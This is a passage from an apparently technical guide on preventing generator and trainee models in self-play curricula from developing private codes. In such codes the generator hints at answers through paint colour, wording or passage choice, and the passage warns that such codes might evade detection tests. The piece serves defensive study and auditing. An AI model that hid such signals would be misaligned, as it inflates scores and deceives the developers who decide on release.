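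There is encouraging evidence that the questions are useful beyond one pair of models. Fan, Ye and Lin trained an 8-billion-parameter model on questions from a 4-billion-parameter generator, and its score on maths tests rose from 63.3% to 70.9%, a gain that a private code could not explain. The model scored 71.1% when the questions came from a generator based on the same 8-billion-parameter model.

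The drawback is that the generator can't respond to the trainee's progress. Fan, Ye and Lin argue that such responses are often out of date. A generator may learn to write easier questions for a struggling trainee just as the trainee improves and needs harder ones. When they reproduced R-Zero, the fourth generator's questions were easier for every trainee than the third's, and the fifth's were harder again.

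### Choosing levels instead of building them

A program that makes levels at random can't learn to signal. Developers can keep some of the benefits of a curriculum by having another program choose which of those levels the trainee should practise again. Prioritized Level Replay does this by storing the levels from which the trainee seems to have the most left to learn. In each episode, it either replays one of them or tries a new random level.

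Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, estimate how much a level can teach by subtracting the trainee's expected return from the best return it has achieved there. They also found, first in theory and then in experiments, that it helps to train only on replayed levels and use new ones just for scoring. In unfamiliar mazes, trainees that learned from selected random levels for 250 million steps did significantly better than PAIRED's trainees did after 3 billion.

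Replay can also limit the damage a learned generator does. In the car-racing game where PAIRED's tracks became too simple, Jiang and colleagues combined PAIRED with replay. The resulting agents drove much better than those trained with PAIRED alone on tracks modelled on real Formula One circuits, but still worse than agents trained on purely random tracks.

In the ten-door level, random paint gives no information about where the prize is in a new corridor, but replay can turn the paint into a cue. If the store held only ten corridors, each a different colour, the trainee could memorise where the prize was in each and succeed every time. With 1,000 stored corridors, memorising the most common door for each colour would raise success only to about 15%. Repainting a corridor each time it is replayed would remove that gain too. Selection might still favour pairings of colour and door that suit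 the trainee's habits, since the trainee is more likely to solve those. The scoring rule works against this, because a level loses its priority once the trainee expects to win it.

Random search works only when randomly generated levels are often usable, as they are for mazes made of randomly placed blocks. It is poorly suited to generating programs or questions, because random characters almost never form either. Jiang and colleagues also expect random search to work less well in more complex environments.

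### Basing tasks on real material

Language-model systems can restrict the generator by grounding its tasks in real documents or software. Wei and colleagues advise developers to use large and varied collections of real data for this, and to keep the generator close to the strategy in its original instructions. They also advise against using self-play to improve a model's natural language unless the model also keeps learning from current human language. These measures limit how far a private language could develop.

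SPICE (2025) bases its questions on a collection of documents, while R-Zero and Absolute Zero use none. In a comparison by Fan, Ye and Lin, SPICE averaged 50.2% over nine tests with the smallest of their three models, R-Zero 48.2% and Absolute Zero 46.9%. With a larger model from the same family, SPICE led R-Zero by only 0.2 points.

Grounding the answer doesn't prevent a code. In the ten-door level, the answer is grounded because a random draw outside the generator's control places the prize, but the generator can still signal the prize's location with paint. A generator that works from a document can also signal through its wording or its choice of passage, and choosing among 16 equally suitable passages would let it send four bits. A filter that runs each task and rejects faulty ones, like the one that prevented collapse in Pu and colleagues' experiments, doesn't check for hints either.

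### How much adaptation is worth keeping?

| Measure | What can still happen in the ten-door level | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating partners | The whole group learns one colour code | More agents, and levels that suit no trainee in particular |
| Repainting at random | A code in something useful, such as the corridor's length | Very little for paint, but more for text |
| Other-play on the colours | A code in which surfaces match | Somebody has to list the symmetries |
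| Off-belief learning | A code in any part of the level that the program wrongly treats as fixed | The program must be able to redraw what is hidden |
| CompassPlay's reward | A vague code that helps levels pass the filter | More computing, and a set of reference problems |
| Training at different times | A clue that the fixed solver already understands | No response to the trainee's progress |
| Level replay | Memorised corridors | Random levels have to be usable |
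| Grounded answers | Any colour code | A supply of real material |

The strongest restrictions also remove what makes a learned generator attractive, which is its ability to detect that a trainee keeps failing at one kind of problem and provide more of it. The same feedback lets the generator detect that the trainee responds to red paint.

The evidence on the value of that feedback is mixed. When Wei and colleagues trained a model only to repair a fixed set of bugs from earlier runs, it did worse than the model that kept writing new ones. But the repair-only model also got no practice writing bugs, which they consider a substantial part of the learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing the tasks. The results from DARC and level replay suggest that a curriculum can work well without a generator that continually learns from its trainee's success.

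Redrawing features that don't affect the task is a sensible first step because it preserves all of this feedback. Stronger measures make more sense where the generator controls a lot of text or code, or where a good score on its tasks would lead directly to a decision such as releasing a model.

### What to log, hold out and compare

For each level, developers should record the settings, the random draws, the right answer, the trainee's attempts and the version of the generator. They should note which draws came before the generator made its choices, because it could have signalled only those. They should also save both agents' weights at regular intervals. Developers need these records to check later when a pattern appeared, or to restart training from saved weights with the levels' paint scrambled.

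Developers should keep some tasks that the generator has never influenced or seen, and at least one outsider that has never trained with it. They should also reserve one detection test for the final audit, since training can favour codes that evade the tests it uses.

The most useful routine test compares the trainee's and the outsider's results on the original levels with their results on the same levels after the incidental features are redrawn. Running it at many checkpoints will produce some false alarms, so developers should confirm any positive result on fresh levels before acting on it.

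If developers can do a second training run, they should withhold the trainee's results from the generator in that run and compare the two trainees. If the trainee from the main run does much better than the other on its own generator's tasks but no better on outside ones, the feedback has made the tasks easier to score on without making them more useful, either through a code or because the generator learned to set easier tasks.
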